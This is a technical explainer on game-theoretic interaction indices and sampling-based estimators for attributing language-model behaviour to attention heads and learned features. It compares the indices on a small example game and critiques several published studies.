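### One pair against different backgrounds

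How much two components interact depends on which others are intact. If T is the set of other intact components, the interaction of i and j against that background is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is how much i's marginal contribution changes when j is restored. It is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy.

| Pair | Third component ablated | Third component intact |
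|---|---|---|
| U and P | 1 | 0 |
| U and B | 1 | 0 |
| P and B | 0 | −1 |

The middle column contains the Möbius coefficients, which always use the fully ablated background. An index instead averages over backgrounds. Owen's formula for single components extends to pairs. If each other component is intact with probability q, the expected interaction is 1 − q for U and P, and −q for P and B. Every pair score in the next table averages this expected interaction over q, and the scores differ only in how they weight the values of q.

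| Measure | Weight on q | U and P | P and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | All at q = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | All at q = ½ | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index | Equal from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index, order two | 2(1 − q) | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 6q(1 − q) | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Interaction in the intact model | All at q = 1 | 0 | −1 |

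The order of an index is the size of the largest group it scores. Shapley–Taylor gives most weight to heavily ablated models, while Faith-Shap gives most weight to half-ablated ones. If the Möbius coefficients of all groups larger than two are zero, the background makes no difference and all six measures give the same score for each pair.

### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

For a group S of s components out of n, let Δ_S(T) be the same alternating sum extended to the whole group, and let t be the size of T. Then

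Shapley interaction index of S = sum over all T outside S of [t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] × Δ_S(T),

Banzhaf interaction index of S = (1/2ⁿ⁻ˢ) × sum over all T outside S of Δ_S(T).

The Shapley version samples T by treating the group as one item, shuffling it among the other components, and taking the components that come before it. The Banzhaf version draws T from all subsets of the other components with equal probability. Both measure how strongly a group interacts on average, and they differ only in how they weight each T.

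In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, Roubens and Grabisch (1999) derived both indices from axioms. Linearity (additivity that also covers scaling) and symmetry carry over from the axioms for single scores. The dummy axiom also requires that a component whose contribution never depends on the others has no interactions.

The fourth, the recursive axiom, defines the interaction of i and j as i's score when j is always intact minus i's score when j is always ablated. In the game, P has a Shapley value of 0 if B is always intact and ½ if B is always ablated, so their interaction is −½. This rule determines the score of every group from the scores of single components. The result is the Shapley index if those scores are Shapley values and the Banzhaf index if they are Banzhaf values.

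In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal call the recursive axiom technical and tailor-made. They replace it with a condition on groups whose members have no effect unless all of them are intact. Such a group behaves like one component, so its interaction score should equal the score it would get if its members were merged into a single component. This condition and their other axioms lead to the same two indices.

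Neither index divides up the total, so an auditor can't read the pair scores as shares of the behaviour. In the game, the three Shapley values already sum to 1, and the pair scores add another ½.

### Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start from the requirement that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). At order two, a single component scores v({i}) − v(∅), and a pair scores

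(2/n) × sum over all T outside the pair of Δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. Equivalently, shuffle all the components, let T be those that come before both members of the pair, and average Δᵢⱼ(T) over the orders.

Linearity, symmetry, dummy and this version of efficiency allow more than one index, because they do not settle how to divide UPB's −1 between single components and pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues add an interaction distribution axiom. When a group is too large to score, this axiom divides its coefficient only among its subgroups of the largest size that is scored. Each of the three pairs then gets −1/3, and the single components get none of the −1. The index suits a researcher who wants to divide the whole effect and to credit single components only with what they do alone.

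Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the scores that best predict v. At order two, they minimise

sum over all S of μ(S) × [v(S) − the scores of all single components and pairs inside S]².

The predictions must be exact when every candidate is ablated and when every candidate is intact. Every other set gets the weight

μ(S) ∝ (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)].

At order one, Faith-Shap is the Shapley value. Tsai and colleagues proved that it is the only index defined by a least-squares fit of this kind that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. It suits a researcher who wants a short formula for predicting the results of many different ablations.

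| Index | U | P | B | UP | UB | PB | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 7/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

Faith-Shap divides the −1 from UPB into −1/2 for each pair and +1/6 for each single component. Its predictions of v are 1/6 too high when only one component is intact and 1/6 too low when two are. Shapley–Taylor's predictions are correct when only one component is intact but 1/3 too low when two are, and its total squared error is twice Faith-Shap's.

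### Where the indices disagree

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index inflates interactions. In their example, three components each add 1, and all three together add a further c. They expect each pair to get c/3, as it does under Shapley–Taylor, but the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in total. Subtracting half of each pair's score from the individual score of each component in the pair restores the correct total. Dhamdhere and colleagues report that this leaves each component with 1 − c/3, which is negative when c exceeds 3. However, their definition gives 1 − c/6, which is negative only when c exceeds 6.

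Faith-Shap also gives c/2 for each pair and 1 − c/6 for each component. If c is 9, each component scores −½ even though restoring it always raises v. The scores that best predict v can therefore be poor measures of what a component does by itself.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is a majority vote, where v is 1 if at least two of three components are intact. Each pair has a Shapley interaction index of 0, which they consider a fault because the behaviour depends on combinations of components. The index is 0 because it averages two opposite values. Two components are synergistic (+1) when the third is ablated and redundant (−1) when it is intact. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair +1/3 because it gives more weight to the case where the third is ablated. That score could mislead an auditor more than the zero would, because in the intact model removing any one component has no effect and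 removing two destroys the behaviour.

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the indices assign different signs to the same interaction. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts p because its members may not cooperate. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 that define the payoff. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is 0. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody achieves anything alone, and divides the whole payoff of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each. With p = 0.2, the full payoff and every Shapley–Taylor score are 0, while Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.191.

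Pair scores also shrink as more components can fill the same role. Suppose U needs any one of k interchangeable providers. The Shapley interaction index of any two providers is −1/(k(k − 1)), which is −½ when k = 2 but only −1/90 when k = 10. A small pair score is therefore weak evidence against redundancy.

### Signs and reference states

Earlier sections defined the interaction of two components as their joint removal effect minus the sum of their separate removal effects, which is positive when the components are redundant. Möbius coefficients and the four indices use the opposite sign for pairs. With only two candidates, their values are exactly the negative of the interaction as defined earlier.

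With three or more candidates, changing the sign is not enough, because the two calculations start from different states. Möbius coefficients start from the fully ablated model and restore components, while removal effects start from the intact model and take components away. Grabisch and colleagues define the dual of v as v(N) − v(N∖S), which is the removal effect of S. Applying the Möbius formula to the dual gives the excess joint removal effect of any group of two or more:

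excess for S = (−1)^(|S| + 1) × Δ_S(N∖S).

The sign therefore reverses only for groups with an even number of members. For groups of any size, the background is now the intact model.

| Group | Möbius coefficient (starting with everything ablated) | Removal term (starting with everything intact) |
|---|---|---|
| U | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| UP | 1 | 0 |
| UB | 1 | 0 |
| PB | 0 | 1 |
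| UPB | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

When components are restored to a fully ablated model, U seems to do nothing by itself and to interact with both providers, but when they are removed from the intact model, U seems to account for the whole behaviour by itself, and P and B are the only pair that interacts. Both descriptions are correct. An auditor who wants to know the effect of disabling parts of a working model needs the removal terms.

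Signs are harder to interpret for groups of three. Fujimoto and colleagues explain a positive triple term as one component strengthening the interaction between the other two, but this does not separate redundancy from synergy. The triple term is +1 both when any one of the three components is enough and when all three are necessary. That holds in both columns' conventions, so only the pair terms distinguish the cases. Fujimoto and colleagues also warn that the members of a group with a zero score may still interact. The score means only that there is no simultaneous interaction of the whole group on average.

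Researchers should therefore report the background and the sign convention along with the number. "P and B are redundant when U is intact" is clearer than "the interaction of P and B is −½".

### Averaging over texts

The indices average over different sets of intact components, but v(S) depends on one choice of replacement values. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris instead average over a distribution of texts in the post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*. Generalised cumulant product decomposition (GCPD) and generalised Wick product decomposition (GWPD) both split a function into an average, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs and so on. The inputs can be the outputs of components.

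Let f(X, Y) be the model's output when two components write X and Y. The average interaction is

K is the average of f when X and Y come from the same text, minus the average of f when X and Y come from independently chosen texts.

If f multiplies X and Y, K is their covariance. Suppose both outputs are 1 on the same half of the texts and 0 on the other half. If f is 1 when either output is 1, the same-text average is ½ and the independent average is ¾, so K is −¼. If f is 1 only when both outputs are 1, K is ½ − ¼ = +¼. These signs match the Möbius convention, but they would reverse if one output tended to be high when the other was low. If the two outputs vary independently across texts, K is zero however strongly the components interact, because taking the outputs from different texts doesn't change the average of f.

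The Wick version measures the interaction on one particular text, with outputs x and y:

f(x, y) − average of f(x, Y) − average of f(X, y) + 2 × independent average − same-text average.

In the example, this measure is zero on every normal text because it subtracts the usual amount of interaction for the data. It becomes +½ or −½ only if one output is 1 while the other is 0, which never happens in that data. MacLeod and colleagues hope to use this to detect unfamiliar behaviour after deployment, such as parts of a model combining in a way nobody saw during supervised testing. The post proposes the method but does not test it on a model.

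For component attribution, K is useful for finding interactions that arise when the model processes ordinary text. It is less useful for predicting the effect of deleting a component, since the deleted component's output will no longer vary with anything. MacLeod and colleagues also point out that omitting an interaction from an analysis amounts to assuming it is zero.

### How high an order do features need?

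Pair scores are a good summary only if larger groups add little. Ma, Mei and Sala measured this directly for learned features in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026). They used Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours, including IOI, subject–verb agreement and factual recall, which makes 18 settings. The experiment had four steps:

1. For each prompt, take the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position.
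2. Choose 384 random subsets, keeping each feature with probability ½, and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave everything else in the activation unchanged, including what the features fail to reconstruct.
3. Fit two formulas to the results for 256 subsets. One has a constant and a term for each feature (17 coefficients), and the other adds a term for each pair (137 coefficients).
4. Use both formulas to predict the results for the other 128 subsets.

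The single-feature formula already ranked the unseen subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.9782. Adding pairs raised the average to 0.9959 and improved the correlation in all 18 settings. The subset with the highest predicted score also came closer to the best available subset, with the average shortfall falling from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of results. An equal number of randomly chosen triple terms did worse than the pair terms in every setting, so the gains did not come merely from having more coefficients.

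Ma and colleagues also report the additivity residual, which is the share of variation across subsets that the best formula of a given order leaves unexplained. In the three-component game, single terms explain 11/15 of the variation, pairs another 3/15 and the triple 1/15, so the residual is 27% without pairs and 7% with them. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral, the median estimated residual without pairs was only 2.2%. It rose to 12% when the researchers replaced the features with random directions spanning the same space. Learned features were more additive than random directions in all 18 settings, so how additive a model looks depends partly on the choice of units.

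Combining steering directions (vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour) produced much stronger interactions. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published directions in Llama-3.1 8B, using 1,400 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. The directions' individual effects predicted the ranking of combinations with a correlation of 0.5874, and adding pairwise effects raised it to 0.7790. Pairwise effects reduced the estimated residual from 64% to 39%, which was still too large for them to describe these interventions adequately.

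These residuals include both fitting error and true higher-order interaction. In the main experiment, the estimate with pairs changed by about 21% when the number of fitted subsets rose from 224 to 256, so Ma and colleagues do not treat it as precise, but the improvement in ranking was stable.

The design also excludes the kind of interaction found among the IOI heads. All 16 features come from the same activation, and the researchers record their strengths before removing any, so removing one feature cannot increase another's output. Later layers may still respond to the combined change. Even if the effects of features at one layer add up, the effects of heads in successive layers may not.

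A formula can also miss complete redundancy and still leave only a small residual. Suppose the 16 components are U and 15 interchangeable providers. A random subset almost always includes at least one provider, so v depends almost entirely on whether U is intact. A formula with a single term for U would explain more than 99.99% of the variation across subsets, but it would not predict that removing all 15 providers destroys the behaviour. An exact description needs terms up to order 16. The order needed therefore depends on which ablations matter, and an auditor concerned about one particular joint removal should run that ablation.

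Higher-order interactions may be accompanied by lower-order ones. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that large interactions among input features usually come with interactions among their subsets, so interacting pairs can show where to search for higher-order interactions.

### A measure of synergy among GPT-2 heads

Evidence for attention heads is weaker. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) reports Harsanyi dividends for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, but calculates them from attention patterns rather than from behaviour under ablation. Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head attended to most on 500 maths problems. The value of a group of heads is the entropy of their records, which measures how much the records vary across the problems. The dividend of a pair is then the mutual information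 between the two heads, or how much knowing one head's record reduces uncertainty about the other's.

In the first layer of GPT-2, the pair dividends ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the dividend of heads 0, 1 and 2 was −5.403. Bouchaffra found a negative dividend for every triple computed in the three models and interpreted this as higher-order redundancy.

Sample size is a simpler explanation. If a head's record is different for each of the 500 problems, its entropy is ln 500 = 6.215, the highest value the sample allows. Adding a second head can't raise the joint entropy further, so the mutual information of two such heads is also 6.215, whatever the heads do. Nearly all the BERT pairs have this value. The GPT-2 results also fit this explanation. If head 1 has an entropy of 5.403 and heads 0 and 2 are at the maximum, each pair that includes head 1 has a mutual information of 5.403 and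 the triple scores exactly −5.403.

The paper's Möbius formula gives a pair coefficient equal to the negative of the mutual information, and the appendix adds the missing minus sign. A positive pair dividend in the paper therefore means shared information, whereas a positive Möbius coefficient of v means synergy.

Bouchaffra did ablate heads in a separate pruning test on GPT-2, removing those with the lowest scores, where a head's score was its entropy plus half the sum of its pair dividends. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. At rates up to about 12%, random removal was sometimes better. The test gives some support for using the score to guide pruning, but it provides no evidence for the claimed higher-order redundancy because the score leaves out the triples.

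## Estimating the scores from a limited number of ablations

The Shapley or Banzhaf value of one head in GPT-2 small averages over 2¹⁴³ (about 10⁴³) sets of the other heads. Nobody can run that many ablations, so researchers estimate the values from a sample. Their methods differ in how many evaluations of v they need and in their assumptions about interactions.

### Sampling orders of restoration

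The simplest method, permutation sampling, follows the definition of the Shapley value:

1. Shuffle the components into a random order.
2. Ablate all of them and measure v(∅).
3. Restore them one at a time in that order, measuring v after each step.
4. Credit each component with the change in v when it returns.
5. Repeat with new orders and average each component's credits.

Evaluating one order of 144 heads takes 145 evaluations, so 1,000 orders take about 145,000. Each evaluation runs the model on every test prompt, so 100 prompts would require about 14.5 million forward passes. The credits in each order sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the averages have the right total even after a single order, and a correct total is not evidence that the sample was large enough.

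If a head's credit has a standard deviation of 0.2 logits across orders, its average over 1,000 orders has a standard error of 0.2/√1,000, or about 0.006. If two heads' credits both have this standard deviation and vary independently, the estimated difference between them after m orders has a standard error of 0.2 × √(2/m). For two heads whose values differ by 0.01, the 95% margin of error falls to 0.01 at about 3,100 independent orders, but a researcher would then detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about 6,300 orders.

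These figures assume that the averages are roughly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without that assumption. If every credit lies between −1 and 1, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The empirical Bernstein bound falls between the two because it uses both the range and the observed spread.

| Method | What it uses | Orders for an error of at most 0.01 in one score, at 95% confidence |
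|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Standard deviation of 0.2 | 1,500 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | Standard deviation of 0.2 and a range of −1 to 1 | 5,900 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Range of −1 to 1 | 74,000 |

Hoeffding's bound gives such a large figure because it must also hold for a head whose credit switches between −1 and +1. Both bounds apply only to quantities with a known range, which a logit difference does not have.

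The normal approximation can fail for the very components an auditor hopes to find. When U needs at least one of ten interchangeable providers, each provider gets a credit of 1 in one out of every 110 orders and 0 in the rest. After 100 orders, there is a 40% chance that a given provider has received no credit, in which case its estimated score and estimated standard error are both 0.

### Neuron Shapley

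In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou applied permutation sampling to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that each respond to one pattern anywhere in an image). They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its average, and measured v as the classifier's accuracy on a random batch of 128 images. Two shortcuts made the computation feasible.

One shortcut, truncation, was to remove filters one at a time from the intact network in a random order and stop once accuracy fell below a threshold. The paper gives this threshold as 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. The filters still in place got zero credit for that order. Removing about a tenth of the filters was enough to bring accuracy below the threshold, so truncation saved about nine-tenths of the evaluations.

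The other shortcut came from research on multi-armed bandits, which studies how to divide a limited number of trials among options with unknown payoffs. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the 100 most important filters rather than score every filter precisely. After each order, they used the empirical Bernstein bound to compute a confidence interval for every filter. They kept sampling a filter only while its interval contained the 100th-largest estimate, and stopped when there were no filters left to sample. On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this rule needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary permutation sampling, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

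Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou measured these drops on images they had not used for scoring, so this is a fair test of the top of the ranking. They also ranked filters by their importance for recognising single classes, such as zebras. In the four classes they show, removing the top filters did more damage than removing filters chosen by other methods, including ranking filters by the effect of removing each one alone.

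Negative values were useful too. Ablating the filters with the most negative values raised a face classifier's accuracy at identifying the gender of Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, with little loss on the original test data.

The main run took 21 hours on 100 machines. It used 3,000 orders with up to about 1,500 removals in each, or up to about 4.5 million evaluations in total, although the paper reports 45 million forward passes. With 4.5 million evaluations, the average filter's credit was measured in at most 260 orders.

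Truncation assumes that restoring a component to a broken model changes nothing. This is plausible for accuracy, which can't fall far below the level of guessing, but a logit difference has no such floor. On the IOI task, once the 26 circuit heads of GPT-2 small had been ablated, ablating the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.08. Truncating after the circuit was gone would have missed that effect. One advantage of truncation is that nearly all the measured credits come from networks with at least 90% of their filters, which weakens the objection that Shapley values describe states a model never enters.

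### KernelSHAP

Regression uses every evaluation to score all the components, whereas permutation sampling uses each evaluation to score only one or two. It relies on Faith-Shap's least-squares formula, which gives the Shapley values when it has one term per component and no terms for pairs. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples sets in proportion to the Faith-Shap weights and fits that formula to the sample.

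Because it was unclear whether KernelSHAP's estimates were biased, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built a provably unbiased version and compared the two on tabular prediction tasks. The original had almost no bias, and its estimates varied far less from sample to sample than the unbiased version's. They also reduced the computation needed by evaluating the complement of every sampled set as well. Without this pairing, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many evaluations for the same accuracy, and the unbiased version needed 90 to 17,000 times as many.

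Covert and Lee also suggest sampling until the largest standard error is about 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of sampled sets, so a researcher can use an early estimate of the error to predict how many more sets they will need. If the error is 5% of the gap after 1,000 sets, reaching 1% will take about 25,000 sets in total. The 1% rule is better suited to getting a general picture of the scores than to comparing close ones. If the scores span 2 logits, it allows a standard error of 0.02, which is too large to separate two heads whose scores differ by 0.01.

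### Reusing samples and correcting a proxy

The Banzhaf value allows an even simpler kind of reuse. Sample sets by keeping each component with probability ½, and then estimate

βᵢ ≈ average of v(S) over the sampled sets that contain i − average of v(S) over those that do not.

*Data Banzhaf* (2022), which scores training examples instead of model components, calls this maximum sample reuse. In its experiment on handwritten digits, the resulting rankings stabilized much faster than those from two Shapley estimators.

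When each evaluation is reused for every component, the error depends on how much v varies across random sets, not on how much one component changes it. If v has a standard deviation of 1 logit, 145,000 evaluations give each of 144 heads a standard error of about 0.005. Using the same number of evaluations in separate pairs for each head, with and without it, would give a standard error of 0.009 if the head's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2. Reuse is no longer more accurate once the standard deviation of v exceeds about 1.7 logits. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) avoids this dependence by using regression, with an error guarantee that depends on the size of the Banzhaf values rather than the size of v.

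Another way to reduce the error is to predict most of v first. Because scores are additive,

score on v = score on a proxy v̂ + score on the remainder v − v̂.

If v̂ is an ensemble of decision trees fitted to the sampled sets, we can calculate its scores exactly without running the language model again. We then need sample reuse only to estimate the remainder. If v̂ explains 90% of the variance of v, the standard error in the example above falls from 0.005 to about 0.0017. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) introduced this correction for single components.

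*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extended it to interactions with a method called ProxySHAP. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than earlier methods with both small and large samples. The players in these tests were mostly parts of a model's input, such as table columns, words and image patches, so the results may not carry over to attention heads.

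Correcting the proxy can also make interaction scores worse. Thies and colleagues proved that, for Shapley interactions of up to k components, the variance of the correction grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹/m, where n is the number of components and m is the number of sampled sets. They recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 components or when m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For 144 heads, nᵏ⁻¹ is 144 for pairs and 20,736 for triples.

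Without the correction, a pair of components gets a score of exactly zero if no branch of any tree splits on both. A zero may mean that the two components do not interact, or only that the trees had too little data to find the interaction.

### Fourier coefficients

Searching for interactions among many components requires a different way of writing v. The Fourier coefficient of a group T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × sum over all S of (−1)^|S∩T| × v(S).

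F(T) is the average of v(S) over all sets S, with the sign of v(S) reversed whenever S contains an odd number of T's members. Adding up (−1)^|S∩T| × F(T) over all groups T recovers v(S) exactly. The coefficients can also be converted to other scores. For example, the Banzhaf interaction index of T is (−2)^|T| × F(T), which is the Banzhaf value when T is a single component. The coefficients for the three-component game are as follows.

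| Group | F | Banzhaf value or interaction index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | – |
| U | −3/8 | 3/4 |
| P, and also B | −1/8 | 1/4 |
| UP, and also UB | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| PB | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| UPB | 1/8 | −1 |

The squares of the coefficients show how much each group contributes to the variation of v across random sets.

Fourier coefficients also explain why pairing each set with its complement helps KernelSHAP. The Shapley value of i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the odd-sized groups T that contain i. Swapping the intact and ablated components reverses the sign of every odd-sized group's term and leaves the even-sized groups' terms unchanged. The difference between v(S) and v(N∖S) therefore contains only the odd-sized terms, which determine the Shapley values, and the even-sized terms cancel instead of adding noise.

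Möbius coefficients contain the same information as Fourier coefficients but are harder to estimate. Computing the Möbius coefficient of a group of ten components requires adding and subtracting 1,024 measurements. If the measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has standard deviation 32σ. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the measurements, and averaging reduces the error.

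### SPEX and ProxySPEX

A formula with a term for every group of up to five of GPT-2 small's heads would have about 500 million terms. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid testing them all by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large (sparsity) and that these belong to small groups (low degree). Their method has three steps:

1. Evaluate v on 256 sets, chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins and the results give the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one of them.
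2. Repeat the evaluations after switching chosen components from intact to ablated, or the reverse, in all 256 sets. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched components, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, which allows for some wrong signs.
3. Use the identified coefficients to separate others that share a bin, and continue until nothing new appears.

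With three independent sets of bins, 144 components would take roughly 27,000 evaluations. Kang and colleagues used the method, SPEX, on the inputs of language models, masking words or sentences in texts that contained up to about 1,000 of them. They judged each fit by how well it predicted the model's output on 10,000 random masks. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the output up to 20% better than methods that score each word separately.

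In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) checked an interaction by changing the text. GPT-4o mini answered a simplified trolley problem wrongly 92% of the time. Single-word scores attributed the errors to "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate almost to zero.

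ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reduces the number of evaluations about tenfold by also assuming hierarchy, which means that large interactions usually come with interactions among their subsets. It evaluates v on random sets and fits the results with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest; about 200 were enough in two tests. The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n evaluations, which would be about 2,100 to 8,300 for 144 components.

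To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took the groups with the largest coefficients, dropped one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. It did in more than 80% of cases on average. However, they tested only masked inputs, in two tasks. They also relied on SPEX fits that explained over 90% of the variation, and SPEX fits well only where v is sparse.

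The assumptions can fail for components in several ways:

- **Many substitutes.** If any one of ten components is enough for a behaviour, all 1,023 groups have coefficients of the same tiny size, 1/1,024. No short list describes v, and only about five of 5,000 random sets would leave out all ten.
- **Cancelling components.** If v is 1 when exactly one of two components is intact and 0 otherwise, the pair has a coefficient of −½ and each component alone has 0. This function is sparse but not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees do badly on a synthetic function of this kind, built from ten five-way interactions.
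- **Many moderate interactions.** Large coefficients then share bins, and SPEX cannot separate them. Kang and colleagues state that their method can fail when v is not sparse.

### Pruning heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three groups of 96 heads separately, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. For each group, they zero-ablated 5,000 random subsets of the heads and measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

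They then used the fitted formula to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both a linear formula without interactions and the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size, in every group and at every number of heads they tried. Some pruned models outperformed the intact one.

The comparison with the linear formula is the most useful one because both formulas used the same ablations. It suggests that including interactions helped to predict which heads the model could do without. However, the test had only 111 questions, so an accuracy of around 65% has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points.

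Butler and colleagues also report that heads in the early layers act almost independently, while interactions account for more of the variation in later layers and occur mostly within a layer. The ablation method may have caused some of the within-layer interactions. To compensate for the missing heads, Butler and colleagues multiplied each layer's combined output by 32 divided by the number of heads left in it. Removing one head therefore increases the contribution of every remaining head in the same layer, even if the heads don't interact in the original model. Measuring accuracy instead of logits can also add interactions. The same rescaling applied at every depth, so it does not by itself explain why later layers showed more interaction.

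The design also cannot detect interactions between distant layers. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads are in layers 0 and 3 and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so three-layer groups would miss interactions between them.

### Error from sets, error from prompts, and bias

Sampling more component sets reduces only the error from sampling those sets. The prompts are also a sample, and the error they contribute depends on how many there are.

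| Source of error | Approximate size | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled sets | Standard deviation across orders / √(number of orders) | Sample more orders or sets |
| Sampled prompts | Standard deviation across prompts / √(number of prompts) | Use more prompts |
| Bias | Does not shrink as the sample grows | Change the method, or check it against exact ablations |

Suppose a head's credit has a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, and its Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 1,000 orders on the same 100 prompts, sampling orders contributes an error of 0.006 and sampling prompts contributes 0.05. Using ten times as many orders would barely change the total error. Using 100 orders on 1,000 prompts would take the same number of forward passes as the original design and halve the total error, to about 0.026. Large variation between prompts is realistic,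 since the effect of patching most heads in the IOI circuit varies across prompts by more than its average.

Covert and Lee draw a new random example for every sampled set. By additivity, the result still estimates the average Shapley value over all examples. In their tests, this was much faster than evaluating every set on the whole dataset, which was too slow to finish.

Bias can come from truncation, an uncorrected proxy, or a formula that leaves out interactions. It can also come from choosing the wrong v, in which case even an exact calculation gives a misleading score.

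### Precise scores that fail under intervention

Two studies from October 2026 compared scores for learned features with the effects of changing those features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. SHAP values have an exact formula for a linear classifier, so these scores had no error from sampling component sets.

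Xie and Al-Moubayed then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". Across 116 features, the size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of only 0.256 with the size of the effect of strengthening that feature. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.054, indistinguishable from zero. Using a small neural network as the classifier helped little. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another far better there, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between scoring methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

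They also tried edits with a known effect. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored 0.792 at picking out the features whose activation had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.520.

The results are probably weak because the SHAP values divide up the classifier's output, while the interventions measure GPT-2's output. A feature can help a classifier recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to predict the next word. The study is therefore not evidence against Shapley values computed from ablations of the language model itself. It covers one layer and one task, and the chosen logit difference moved in the expected direction for only 70–77% of the edits.

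*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a more general reason. Many methods look for important features by measuring how their activations vary with the output on ordinary text. Suppose two features always have the same value on ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A classifier that uses the first feature has a slope of 1, but changing that feature has no effect on the output. Guo and colleagues proved that such observations generally cannot determine even the sign of an intervention's effect when the intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they do not vary on ordinary text.

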